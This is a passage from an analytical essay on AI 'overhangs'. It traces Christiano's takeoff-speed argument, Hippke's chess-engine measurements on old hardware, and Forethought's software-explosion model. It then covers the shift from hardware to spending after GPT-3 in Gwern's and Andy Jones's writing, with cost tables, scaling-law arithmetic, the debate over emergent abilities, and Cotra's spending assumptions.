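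Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and expects that weaker AI to already transform the world. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

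Applied to hardware, his reasoning implies that weaker systems would already have used much of the excess, because if computers were cheap and a mediocre AI could do paid work on them, somebody would run it. The best counterargument comes from Shulman and Sandberg's own survey, which found that extra hardware had done little for AI in many fields. But their argument then requires hardware to matter little before the breakthrough and a great deal after it. This is possible, since ten thousand copies of a program that can't do a job still can't do it, but it requires a sharp line between programs that can use more hardware and programs that can't, and Christiano doubts that there is one.

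Suppose the line is blurry, and an AI can do some share of a project's many tasks at 256 times human speed while people do the rest at their usual pace. The tasks have to be done one after another.

| Share of the work the AI can do | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 72 times |
| 100% | 256 times |

If the AI ran only at human speed, every entry in the right-hand column would be 1. So the spare hardware does speed up projects early, as Christiano expected, and a project moves twice as fast when the AI can do only half the work. But most of the gain comes at the end, because the remaining human tasks limit the speed of the whole project until then. Going from 90% to 100% of the work done by AI makes the project about 26 times faster, and how sudden this feels depends on how long that step takes.

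Christiano expected the whole process to take a few years. Yudkowsky, replying to him in 2021, thought the last part could be far shorter, and objected that an AI with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that a nuclear pile behaves very differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. He also cited chimpanzees again, which have most of the human brain's design but almost none of the human impact. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, and so should leave fewer large gains undiscovered. Neither analogy shows how long the last part would take.

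### What chess programs can show

In chess, researchers can measure an overhang after the fact by running modern software on old hardware. Michael Hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang*, published in August 2020. His reference point was 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue relied on computing power, with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips running what are now simple algorithms. Hippke asked how small a computer could have done the same with better algorithms.

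He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and opponents that included older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. To imitate a slower computer, he limited how many positions the program could examine. He then used old benchmarks to match each speed to a processor and a year. He measured strength in Elo points, the standard chess rating, in which a player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76%.

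Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS, so an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years at its largest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The overhang was smaller on still older machines, because no algorithm can do much with very little computing power.

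He repeated the work in July 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Christiano had already asked a related question in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which proposed comparing the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one, each on both old and new hardware. If the modern program were better only on modern machines, the progress would have come from adapting to bigger computers, and there would have been no overhang in the 1990s.

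This time Hippke halved the computing power twelve times in a row and measured the rating lost at each step. The first four halvings lowered the rating by 14, 20, 28 and 35 points, and the last three by 277, 201 and 335. The full 4,096-fold cut took Stockfish from 3,302 points to 1,903. The individual steps are noisy, and he used 100 games for some of them, too few to reliably distinguish a 14-point difference from none. But extra computing power clearly helped enormously when there was little of it and barely at all when there was plenty. This is evidence against the assumption that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, at least for one program playing one game.

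In Hippke's new estimate, Stockfish could reach Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, whereas the PC programs of the time got there only around 2006. He called this an overhang of about ten years and said that his first method had implied something closer to fifteen. The dates are the least certain part of the estimate. By his table, Stockfish needs to examine about 80,000 positions a move to play at Kasparov's level, or about 3,700 a second at his average of 22.5 seconds a move. He also lists a 1995 Pentium that managed 6,200 a second, so the true date may be a little earlier than 1997.

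The chess results support only part of the hardware-overhang idea. Hardware ran about a decade ahead of software, and the excess was about as large as in the illustration of 256 copies. But the excess didn't produce a sudden jump in chess software. Programmers closed the gap through many small improvements, and each new program used some of the excess as soon as it came out. Only Deep Blue reached Kasparov's level early, and IBM achieved that by building a far bigger machine.

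Discovering those improvements also took computing power. Stockfish's developers test changes to the program by having it play thousands of fast games, which the developers of 1994 could not have done on their own machines. The final program would have run on a 486, but it isn't clear that anyone with only a 486 could have developed it. If the same is true of AI, software progress isn't independent of hardware, because researchers need hardware to find better software.

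Hippke guessed that future programs would gain less than a thousandfold on such old machines. He also found that neural-network chess programs coped worse with slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero, for example, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach 3,000 points on a Pentium. Programs that need more memory than older machines have, or a kind of chip they lack, can't use those machines, however much computing power they have in total. For AI that runs only on the latest specialised chips, only those chips count towards the overhang.

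### Improving software on fixed hardware

The modern form of the argument doesn't need hardware to sit idle for decades. Forethought considers a point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research, including choosing questions, designing experiments and training new models. Developers could then run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers would improve the software, allowing the same chips to run more or better researchers, which would improve the software further. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. It counts as an overhang if present algorithms waste most of the hardware they run on, because better algorithms would then use the wasted capacity.

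Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. In the simplest model, each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency for language models now doubles every six months. Starting from there, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) would take the following times.

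| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 months |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | about 500 years |

If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain equals three years of ordinary progress. With r = 2, progress would end up about 1.4 years ahead of that trend. With r = 1, it would end up two years behind, because the trend includes more and better chips, while this scenario holds chips fixed. In practice, companies would keep buying chips and automated researchers would speed up the first doubling, so these figures probably understate the pace.

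Forethought estimated whether r is above or below 1 by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, if efficiency doubles twice in a year while the research workforce doubles once, r is 2. Forethought concluded that software has probably improved faster than the workforce has grown, so the loop would accelerate.

The main objection is that researchers also need compute for experiments, and their supply of it has been growing too. Some of the progress that the comparison attributes to labor may therefore be due to compute. Suppose a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 2.5, which implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labor. If compute grows fivefold a year and the workforce twofold, total research input grows about 2.9-fold a year (5^0.4 × 2^0.6), and r falls from 2 to 1.3. If the chips are fixed, only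 labor can grow, and its weight of 0.6 reduces the feedback strength to about 0.8, so progress slows down.

The answer reverses again if better software makes each automated researcher smarter and also reduces the compute it needs. Forethought notes that developers can turn efficiency into capability by training a larger model on the same budget. If every doubling of efficiency were worth two doublings of research labor, 0.8 would become 1.6. Plausible assumptions can put the result above or below the threshold, and none of the three inputs (the weight on compute, the growth of the workforce, the value of a smarter researcher) is known well enough to determine which is right.

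Training time is the other obstacle. If each generation takes 100 days to train and ten generations must be trained in sequence, training alone takes 2.7 years, longer than the 20 months in the fastest row of the table. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and experiments. If every run took half as long as the one before, all ten would fit into 200 days. But a developer has to divide each efficiency gain between finishing sooner and training a more capable successor, and one that uses a twofold gain to halve the length of a run has nothing left over to make the model larger.

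## How did GPT-3 move the idea from hardware to spending?

On May 28, 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model it had trained only to predict the next word in text from the internet. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, which was 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2 and about ten times as many as any comparable model. Its design dated from early 2018, but GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples typed before the question. This let it add numbers, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve word analogies from American college-entrance tests, none of which OpenAI had specifically trained it to do.

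In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 retrospective, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled that most people were at first disappointed by the GPT-3 paper, because so much extra size had raised the benchmark scores only moderately. Gwern had drawn the opposite conclusion, because he had expected the returns to size to start flattening by about 100 billion parameters, and they hadn't.

Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, worked from a scaling law that OpenAI had fitted to its own models:

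prediction error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in PFLOPS-days. One PFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the error by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 PFLOPS-days, which gives an error of 1.73, and a run a thousand times larger would reach 1.24, or 28% lower. Gwern thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had halved the error, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed units. The 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms, while formulas like this one normally use natural logarithms. In those units, GPT-2's error would be 2.3 and the improvement about a quarter. Correcting the units strengthens his case, because another thousandfold increase would then cut the error by at least as large a proportion as the step that had just surprised him. He admitted he couldn't say which new abilities would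 come with it, and he knew of nobody who could.

From this he argued for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, they can get more and more sophisticated behaviour by training larger networks on enough varied data. If that is right, AI needs someone to pay for the next training run rather than McCarthy's Newtons and Einsteins.

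### Gwern's "hardware overhang"

Gwern had already used "overhang" in the older sense that spring. His newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) applies the phrase "neural net hardware overhang" to the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown had measured. As in the LessWrong wiki's definition, better algorithms had let the same machines do far more.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses "hardware overhang" several times, but in a new sense. Gwern wrote that the overhang implies "the limiting factor here is less hardware than human". The open question was whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment and invest heavily in scaling. In a footnote, he claimed that the world's computers and science budgets could have produced GPT-3 decades earlier, and he asked what people could do with "today's hardware & budgets that we just don't know or care to do". He estimated that GPT-3 cost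 a few million dollars, about the same as the reputed cost of the final version of Deep Blue in 1997, and less than one five-thousandth of what governments had spent on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. He also estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million to train, even if nothing got cheaper.

Gwern also retold the history of AI in these terms. In 1998, Moravec had forecast that supercomputers powerful enough for human-level AI would exist years before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. AI would have to wait for a machine costing about $1,000. Gwern thought AlexNet had confirmed this, since a graduate student trained it in 2012 on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. This partly answers Robin Hanson's question to Moravec about whose hardware matters.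 Until 2012, the hardware that mattered was what a graduate student could get, but GPT-3 suggested that one organisation with a few million dollars could advance the whole field.

A footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* contrasts the two meanings. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that, by the usual estimates of the brain's computing power, supercomputers should be nearing human intelligence. Since they weren't, he concluded that AI was missing something fundamental, which is the reasoning behind a hardware overhang. Gwern agreed that the software of 1999 wasn't making progress, but thought this was because nobody had tried. No owner would have let researchers tie up a supercomputer for years to make the small, repeated improvements neural networks needed. He also quoted Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, who remembered building a neural network as a student in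 about 1981, running it for a night and a day without success, and going back to other methods. Gwern estimated that a modern graphics processor could do the same amount of calculation in under a millisecond. If he was right, the algorithms were missing because researchers lacked computing time, which someone could have paid for.

Gwern kept revising the essay. It contains remarks dated October and December 2020, so we can't assume that in May he was already using "hardware overhang" to describe budgets. Someone else wrote the first clearly dated text that uses the new meaning.

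### Jones's definition

On July 28, 2020, the technology news site Slashdot excerpted *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, a LessWrong post by Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London. Jones (2020) defined an overhang as a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't, "because no-one's realised it's possible". When somebody does realise, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that the world was already in an overhang. He thought people could build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than any that existed, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

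Jones was responding to "Developmental Stages of GPTs", a post by another LessWrong user, orthonormal. *Are we in an AI overhang?* opens with a line from that post, which says that one development "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". This follows from the older sense of the term, since the more computing power developers already put into their models, the less of it lies idle when a better program comes along. Jones dropped the word "hardware" and applied "overhang" to the models that orthonormal was discussing.

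Jones's definition doesn't mention computers or programs. By that definition, an overhang exists only if people can already build transformative AI, but he went on to argue only that they could build something much larger than GPT-3, which might turn out to be transformative. The rest of his post is mostly about whether anyone could afford to build it.

### The arithmetic

Jones started from an estimate that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute, and guessed at another $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, which he rounded to $100 billion for the three. Even a $1 billion model would cost only about 1% of that. Waymo, the self-driving-car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market. Jones wrote that the only thing missing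 was for executives to stop treating language models as speculative research and start asking when they would turn a profit.

He then worked out two prices for a PFLOPS-day. The first was based on the V100, the Nvidia data-center processor behind the $5 million estimate, which he took to cost $10,000 and perform 30 × 10^12 operations a second. Spread over one year, the purchase price comes to $27.40 a day. A PFLOPS-day needs 33 of these chips for a day, which costs about $910. Jones rounded this to $1,000.

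For the second price he used the RTX 2080 Ti, a $1,000 consumer graphics card that could do 125 × 10^12 operations a second on its tensor cores, circuits built for neural-network arithmetic. Spread over a year, that is $2.74 a day for an eighth of a PFLOPS, or about $22 per PFLOPS-day, which he gave as $25. Most of the fortyfold difference between the two prices comes from the cheaper card. He blamed Nvidia's market power for much of the cost of data-center chips. The $5 million estimate had also left out the V100's tensor cores.

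Applied to the 3,640 PFLOPS-days of GPT-3, the two prices give the following costs for compute alone.

| Training run | PFLOPS-days | At $1,000 each | At $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times larger | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times larger | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Even at the higher price, the hundredfold step would have taken about 1% of what one of these companies spent in a year. The thousandfold step would have taken about 9%, enough to require a board decision. Jones put the cost of the thousandfold step at $1 billion, which fits GPT-3's actual compute only if a PFLOPS-day costs about $275, between his two prices. He concluded that existing technology budgets could plausibly support another 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in the very near term.

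The $25 price looks much too low. Jones suspected this because someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner if compute had been that cheap, and he kept the figure only as a lower bound. Today's largest runs cost roughly $500 million for 10^26 FLOP, or about $430 per PFLOPS-day. Even after six years of better chips, that is about 17 times his lower price and a little under half his higher one. Differences in what cost estimates include probably don't explain a 17-fold gap.

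In *Are we in an AI overhang?* Jones also described obstacles that money might not remove. The scaling law might fail at around 10,000 PFLOPS-days, less than three times GPT-3's total, and GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A training run a thousand times larger than GPT-3's would need about 10 trillion tokens of text and perhaps 500,000 networked processors, compared with about 500 for GPT-3. He also considered the supply of chips, the cost of running the finished model, and the risk that competition would wipe out the profit, though he doubted that the last two would stop anyone.

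His forecast was in months, but he said that three of these obstacles, longer inputs, networking on that scale and extra chip production, might each take more than a few months to sort out. Chip production matters most for the meaning of "overhang", because in a hardware overhang the machines already exist, and here a good part of them still had to be made. By his estimate, GPT-3 had used hardware worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales, so one company making the hundredfold jump would need about a whole quarter's output, and several companies at once would use up the supply.

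### A missing belief

Jones and Gwern agreed that the missing piece was the belief that a much larger model would be worth its price. GPT-3 mattered as evidence for that belief. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* has an epigraph from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Once scientists know a problem has an answer, he thought, they are about halfway to solving it.

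In a spending overhang, the missing piece is a belief, which a persuasive enough announcement can supply, whereas announcing an overhang doesn't help anyone find a missing algorithm. One commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* objected to giving the post attention for this reason, calling it in effect a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. The person who chose it for LessWrong's curated list had weighed the same worry and decided that the view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, that the post had spread widely anyway, and that open discussion would help people coordinate.

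The excess still included chips, but it now also included the research and capital budgets of the largest technology companies. Gwern thought Google had the hardware, budgets and people to build a model of GPT-4's class.

The money also buys something different. Sandberg and Bostrom had pictured a finished program running in many copies on spare machines, whereas Jones pictured a single model, trained once at 100 or 1,000 times the scale. That model could still run in many copies, because training costs so much more than running. Gwern made this point under Jones's post and named it the "neural net overhang". GPT-3, he wrote, "cost millions of dollars to train, but pennies to run". The owner can also compress the finished network into a much smaller model, adapt it cheaply to related tasks, or use the lessons learned to train the next one for less. When OpenAI retrained its *Dota 2* program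 from scratch, the new version needed only 20% of the original training to win 98% of its games against the old one. A company that uses up a spending overhang therefore creates a hardware overhang, but only for running copies of the new model.

Jones's figures show how many copies that could be. GPT-3 wrote about 500 pages per dollar, so another $5 million would have paid for 2.5 billion pages. He predicted $2 a page for a model scaled up 1,000 times, which seems too high. He also assumed that training text grows with the square root of compute. If so, the model grows only by about the square root of 1,000, or 32 times, and a page would cost about six cents.

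### Did Google lack conviction or a reason?

If the money was available, it was unclear why nobody had spent it. One commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* pointed out that Google had invented the transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses, and that GPT-2 had already caused a stir. Since people at Google weren't stupid, the commenter reasoned, they might have trained such models in private, or there might be a technical reason why models couldn't grow so much in one go.

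Gwern replied that Google had no such model because its researchers did not believe in scaling. Google Brain, one of its two AI laboratories, was too practical and focused on the short term to spend heavily on speculation, and would build a giant model mainly if it could use it in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind, the other, believed that general intelligence required working out the brain's components one at a time. It would scale up a component that worked, but did not expect scale to produce the components. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind and could not win by DeepMind's method, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. Its rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily, but he wrote that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar point about the earlier history of neural networks, saying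 that the ideas already existed and people had needed data, compute and the conviction that the combination would work.

Other commenters thought Google had good reasons. One suggested there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right for the next five years or so. The commenter argued that massive computing would also have improved the algorithms of 1997 without making them economically useful, and that the language models of 2020 might be in the same position. The commenter also asked whether a company that spent $20 billion training a model would ever earn the money back if competitors soon caught up. Another commenter doubted that Google had much use for GPT-3, since it probably cost much more to run than Gmail's text predictor and the extra accuracy might not be worth much. Google already used a smaller language model in its search engine.

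The reply to the first of these was that a 30% chance of failure still leaves a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology, and that only a fool would refuse to risk a billion dollars on that. At those odds, a company would break even if it expected to keep just 0.14% of the trillion, so the worry about competitors isn't enough reason to reject the bet. The 70% is harder to defend, because the doubting commenter had suggested 30% only as a minimum chance of failure, and the reply counted the rest as the chance of success. An executive who thought a hundredfold larger model would simply write smoother prose had no reason to accept 70%. The later essay *larger language models may disappoint you* takes that view, predicting that bigger models would produce text that sounds more like reasoning without being smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't.

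As a test, Gwern proposed watching whether organisations outside the handful already working on large models joined in. On October 26, 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* noted that no model had come near GPT-3, and that no comparable one had even passed the previous record of 17 billion parameters. But five months is a short time to plan, pay for and finish such a run, and the lack of rival models doesn't show whether competitors lacked conviction or had sound business reasons to wait. Two years after the post, Gwern wrote in the comments that both of Google's laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling, DeepMind fairly quickly. That suggests their doubts had been more about the evidence than about their budgets, which fits Jones's view that they lacked belief. It also suggests that they were easier to persuade than Gwern had made out.

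### The old meaning survives

The older sense remained in use. On August 5, 2020, about a week after Slashdot ran the excerpt, Hippke published *Measuring hardware overhang*, a study of modern chess software on old processors. It links to Jones's post, but it uses "overhang" to mean the gap between old and new algorithms on the same machine and does not consider spending.

Readers also coined their own terms. One commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* proposed an "architecture overhang" of unused chip designs, a "temporal resolution overhang" because computers run faster than brains, and an "inference overhang" of spare capacity after training. In a later LessWrong thread, *prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang*, the poster meant that hardware was ahead of algorithms. A reader pointed out that this already had a name, "hardware overhang", which was more than ten years old.

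None of these texts contains the phrase "spending overhang", "funding overhang" or "investment overhang". Jones came close with a section headed "Investment Bounds", and Gwern with the phrase "hardware & budgets". Jones tied "overhang" to money most directly nine months later, when he withdrew his forecast of the timing. He said he still believed in an overhang of several orders of magnitude, meaning that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets.

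## What does a spending overhang predict about sudden jumps?

The largest jump a spending overhang can produce is the ratio of what a developer could afford to spend on a training run to what developers already spend. Jones estimated that the compute for GPT-3 cost $5 million. A company willing to spend $500 million could therefore scale up 100-fold, and one willing to spend $5 billion could scale up 1,000-fold.

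We can convert a hundredfold gap into years by comparing it with the growth trend in training compute. *Are we in an AI overhang?* assumes that the compute in the largest training runs doubles every 3.5 months, which is about 10.8-fold growth a year. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so the gap equals 1.9 years of growth at that rate. At fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's later estimate, it equals 3.3 years. Subtracting the time developers take to close the gap gives how far ahead of the trend they end up.

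| Time to close a 100-fold gap | Years ahead of a 10.8-fold trend | Years ahead of a fourfold trend |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 years | −1.1 | 0.3 |

On either trend, there is a clear jump if developers close the gap in six months, but hardly any if they take three years. Cheaper chips raise the figures slightly in the slow cases. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, a budget 100 times larger buys 230 times as much compute after three years, and the bottom row becomes −0.7 and 0.9.

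In July 2020 the faster trend was the one forecasters knew, and Jones pointed out that most of it came from rising investment. Developers were already using up the spending overhang year by year. If they had continued at that pace, the hundredfold run would have arrived around the middle of 2022. Jones was predicting that they would make the same increase in one step.

He also thought that if a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 were plainly better than people at a wide range of paid work, investors or governments might pay for another thousandfold increase, up to about $1 trillion a model. He compared this to the Apollo program, which took a share of the American economy worth about $1 trillion today. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion is a 200,000-fold increase, equal to 5.1 years of growth on the fast trend and 8.8 on the slow one. Both are less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires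 for a moderate discontinuity.

How long it takes to close the gap depends mostly on chips. If a company takes four months to get them, two to connect them and fix the faults, and three to train the model, it closes the gap in nine months and ends up 1.2 or 2.6 years ahead. Jones estimates that a single hundredfold run would need about three months of Nvidia's data-center sales. Competition gives each company a reason to hurry, but if four ordered at once, Nvidia would need about a year to supply them all, even if it sold to nobody else.

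### What a hundredfold run buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how error falls with compute. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from the web, and fitted this law to the results:

prediction error = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is again training compute in PFLOPS-days. Increasing it a hundredfold multiplies the error by 100^(−0.050) = 0.79, a cut of 21%. The exact exponent doesn't matter much. A simpler fit in the same paper has an exponent of 0.057, which gives a 23% cut, and the 0.048 that Gwern used gives 20%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a separate model and also found an exponent of about one-twentieth.

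The law gives an error of 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 PFLOPS-days and 1.40 for a run 100 times larger. The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so these errors correspond to typical probabilities of 17% and 25%. The larger run makes the model noticeably better at guessing the next token, but the improvement isn't dramatic on this measure.

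The prediction is an extrapolation. Of the models with known compute in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, about 80% used between roughly 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the published scaling laws diverge strongly above that range. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a run 100 times larger would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues expected their law relating error to compute to fail eventually. Their recipe used most of any extra compute for a larger model, so a hundredfold increase in compute came with only about 3.3 times as much text. They had also measured how low the error can go with a given amount of text, and the two laws contradict each other at around 10,000 PFLOPS-days, a figure they warned could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. This is the limit that worried Jones. Developers later adopted Chinchilla scaling, which doubles the text whenever it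 doubles the model, so a hundredfold increase in compute comes with ten times as much text. Under the 2020 data law, error could then fall with compute with an exponent of 0.0475, so close to the compute law's 0.050 that the contradiction almost disappears, provided there is enough text.

A 21% cut may also understate the improvement, because some of the error can never go away. People could have continued most sentences in several ways, so even a perfect model would often fail to guess the next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds this floor to the scaling law:

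error = floor + A × C^(−α)

A and α are constants fitted to the data. According to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), the floor can't be worked out from text alone, because that requires asking people which continuations are plausible. If the floor were 1.0, for illustration, GPT-3's avoidable error would be 0.76 and the larger model's would be 0.40, nearly half lower. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that even a small step towards the floor might greatly improve quality.

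### Do new skills arrive suddenly?

Kaplan and colleagues compared the error curve to economic growth, which can continue steadily for decades without showing which inventions caused it. They did not assume that a smooth fall in error meant smooth gains in skill.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance typically stays at the level of random guessing until the model reaches a certain size, then rises well above that level. Reported cases include multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. If skills do appear this way, a company paying for a hundredfold larger training run cannot know beforehand which skills the model will have.

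In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these leaps come from how researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument that an all-or-nothing score can leap even if the chance of a correct step rises smoothly. For example, a model asked to write a ten-digit number might get a point only if every digit is right.

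| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Progress looks sudden to a researcher who counts only fully correct answers and steady to one who scores each digit. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

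Scoring can't fully explain sudden jumps, though, if the scaling law for average error also applies to each task. Suppose the model picks each digit at random according to its own probabilities, and a run a hundred times larger cuts its error on those digits by the usual 21%. The share of fully correct answers then rises by at most nine percentage points, for example from 33% to 41%, however long the answer is. (A model that always chooses its likeliest digit could improve more abruptly.) With random picking, a larger jump means that error on the task fell much faster than error on text in general. Such a drop can easily go unnoticed in the average. If one word in a million belongs to an arithmetic problem, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at arithmetic while its average error barely changed.

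Later work has kept the dispute open. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a study by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear once a model's error falls below a tipping point, even when scored continuously. They therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher error lack it and models with lower error have it. Forecasters can predict error fairly well, but they still have to find out where each tipping point lies. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. This is harder to explain as an effect of scoring, but the models were small, and the result doesn't show how a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would behave. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still describes the suddenness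 of emergent abilities as contested.

Whether the underlying curve is smooth may not matter much for a spending overhang. An employer who needs a correct invoice gets no value from nine correct digits out of ten, so an all-or-nothing score may measure usefulness better than a smooth one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability counts as emergent if it jumps on one measure but rises steadily on another. The smooth curve still helps testers anticipate a useful skill before customers notice it.

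How sudden a jump looks also depends on how much a developer scales up at a time. Suppose a model does a task 5% of the time, one ten times larger does it 40% of the time, and one a hundred times larger does it 90% of the time. A developer that makes each model three times larger than the last will build several in between and see the skill develop. One that goes straight to the hundredfold model will see success rise from 5% to 90% in one step, even though performance increases continuously with size.

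### After the money runs out

A spending overhang produces a sudden jump only once. When a developer is already spending all it can afford, its training runs can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper and its revenue or funding increases, though better methods continue to raise effective compute.

Suppose a company completes the hundredfold step in six months, and its training runs then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.32-fold a year. If the old trend was 10.8-fold growth a year, that trend would catch up 2.1 years after the company began the step. If it was fourfold a year, it would catch up after 4.0 years. From then on, the company's training runs would be smaller than if the old trend had continued.

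But the old trend would have run into the same spending limit, and a jump brings forward spending that would have happened anyway under that trend. If chips account for 1.32-fold of the 10.8-fold annual growth in compute, spending has to account for the other 8.2-fold. At that rate, the $5 million spent on GPT-3's compute would grow to $100 billion in 4.7 years, as much as Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent on research and capital in 2020.

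What happens after a thousandfold step depends on whether the larger model pays for itself, and *Are we in an AI overhang?* describes three outcomes. If the model clearly outperforms people at much of their work, investors keep paying until the largest models take up a substantial share of the world economy. If it can design better algorithms and chips, progress speeds up, and Jones expected something like the slow takeoff Christiano described. If it does neither, growth should fall back to roughly the pace of Moore's law in the 2010s, an outcome he called "merely HyperGoogle".

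Forecasters still expect a slowdown of this kind. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that compute growth will probably begin to slow in about four years. The slowdown would matter less if AI systems were speeding up research by then, which could happen around the same time, according to the post.

### Cotra's willingness to spend

Formal models of AI progress treat the same money very differently than Jones does. The best known is "biological anchors", which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020 to forecast transformative AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods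 of 2020, lowers that figure each year as algorithms improve, and predicts when the largest training run will be big enough.

The prediction depends partly on how much someone is willing to pay for a training run. Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, spending in her best-guess scenario then doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of American GDP, and after that grows by 3% a year, roughly as fast as the economy.

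In Cotra's model, spending grows from $5 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or 2.9-fold a year. This is fast, but slower than the trend Jones started from. The next 200-fold increase, to about 1% of GDP, takes nearly twenty years, so spending reaches its ceiling in the mid-2040s. After that, effective compute still grows 1.8-fold a year, down from 2.3-fold, because chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. The model therefore has a spending overhang without a jump.

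Superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected much less spending than Cotra did, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run in 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts for later years imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years.

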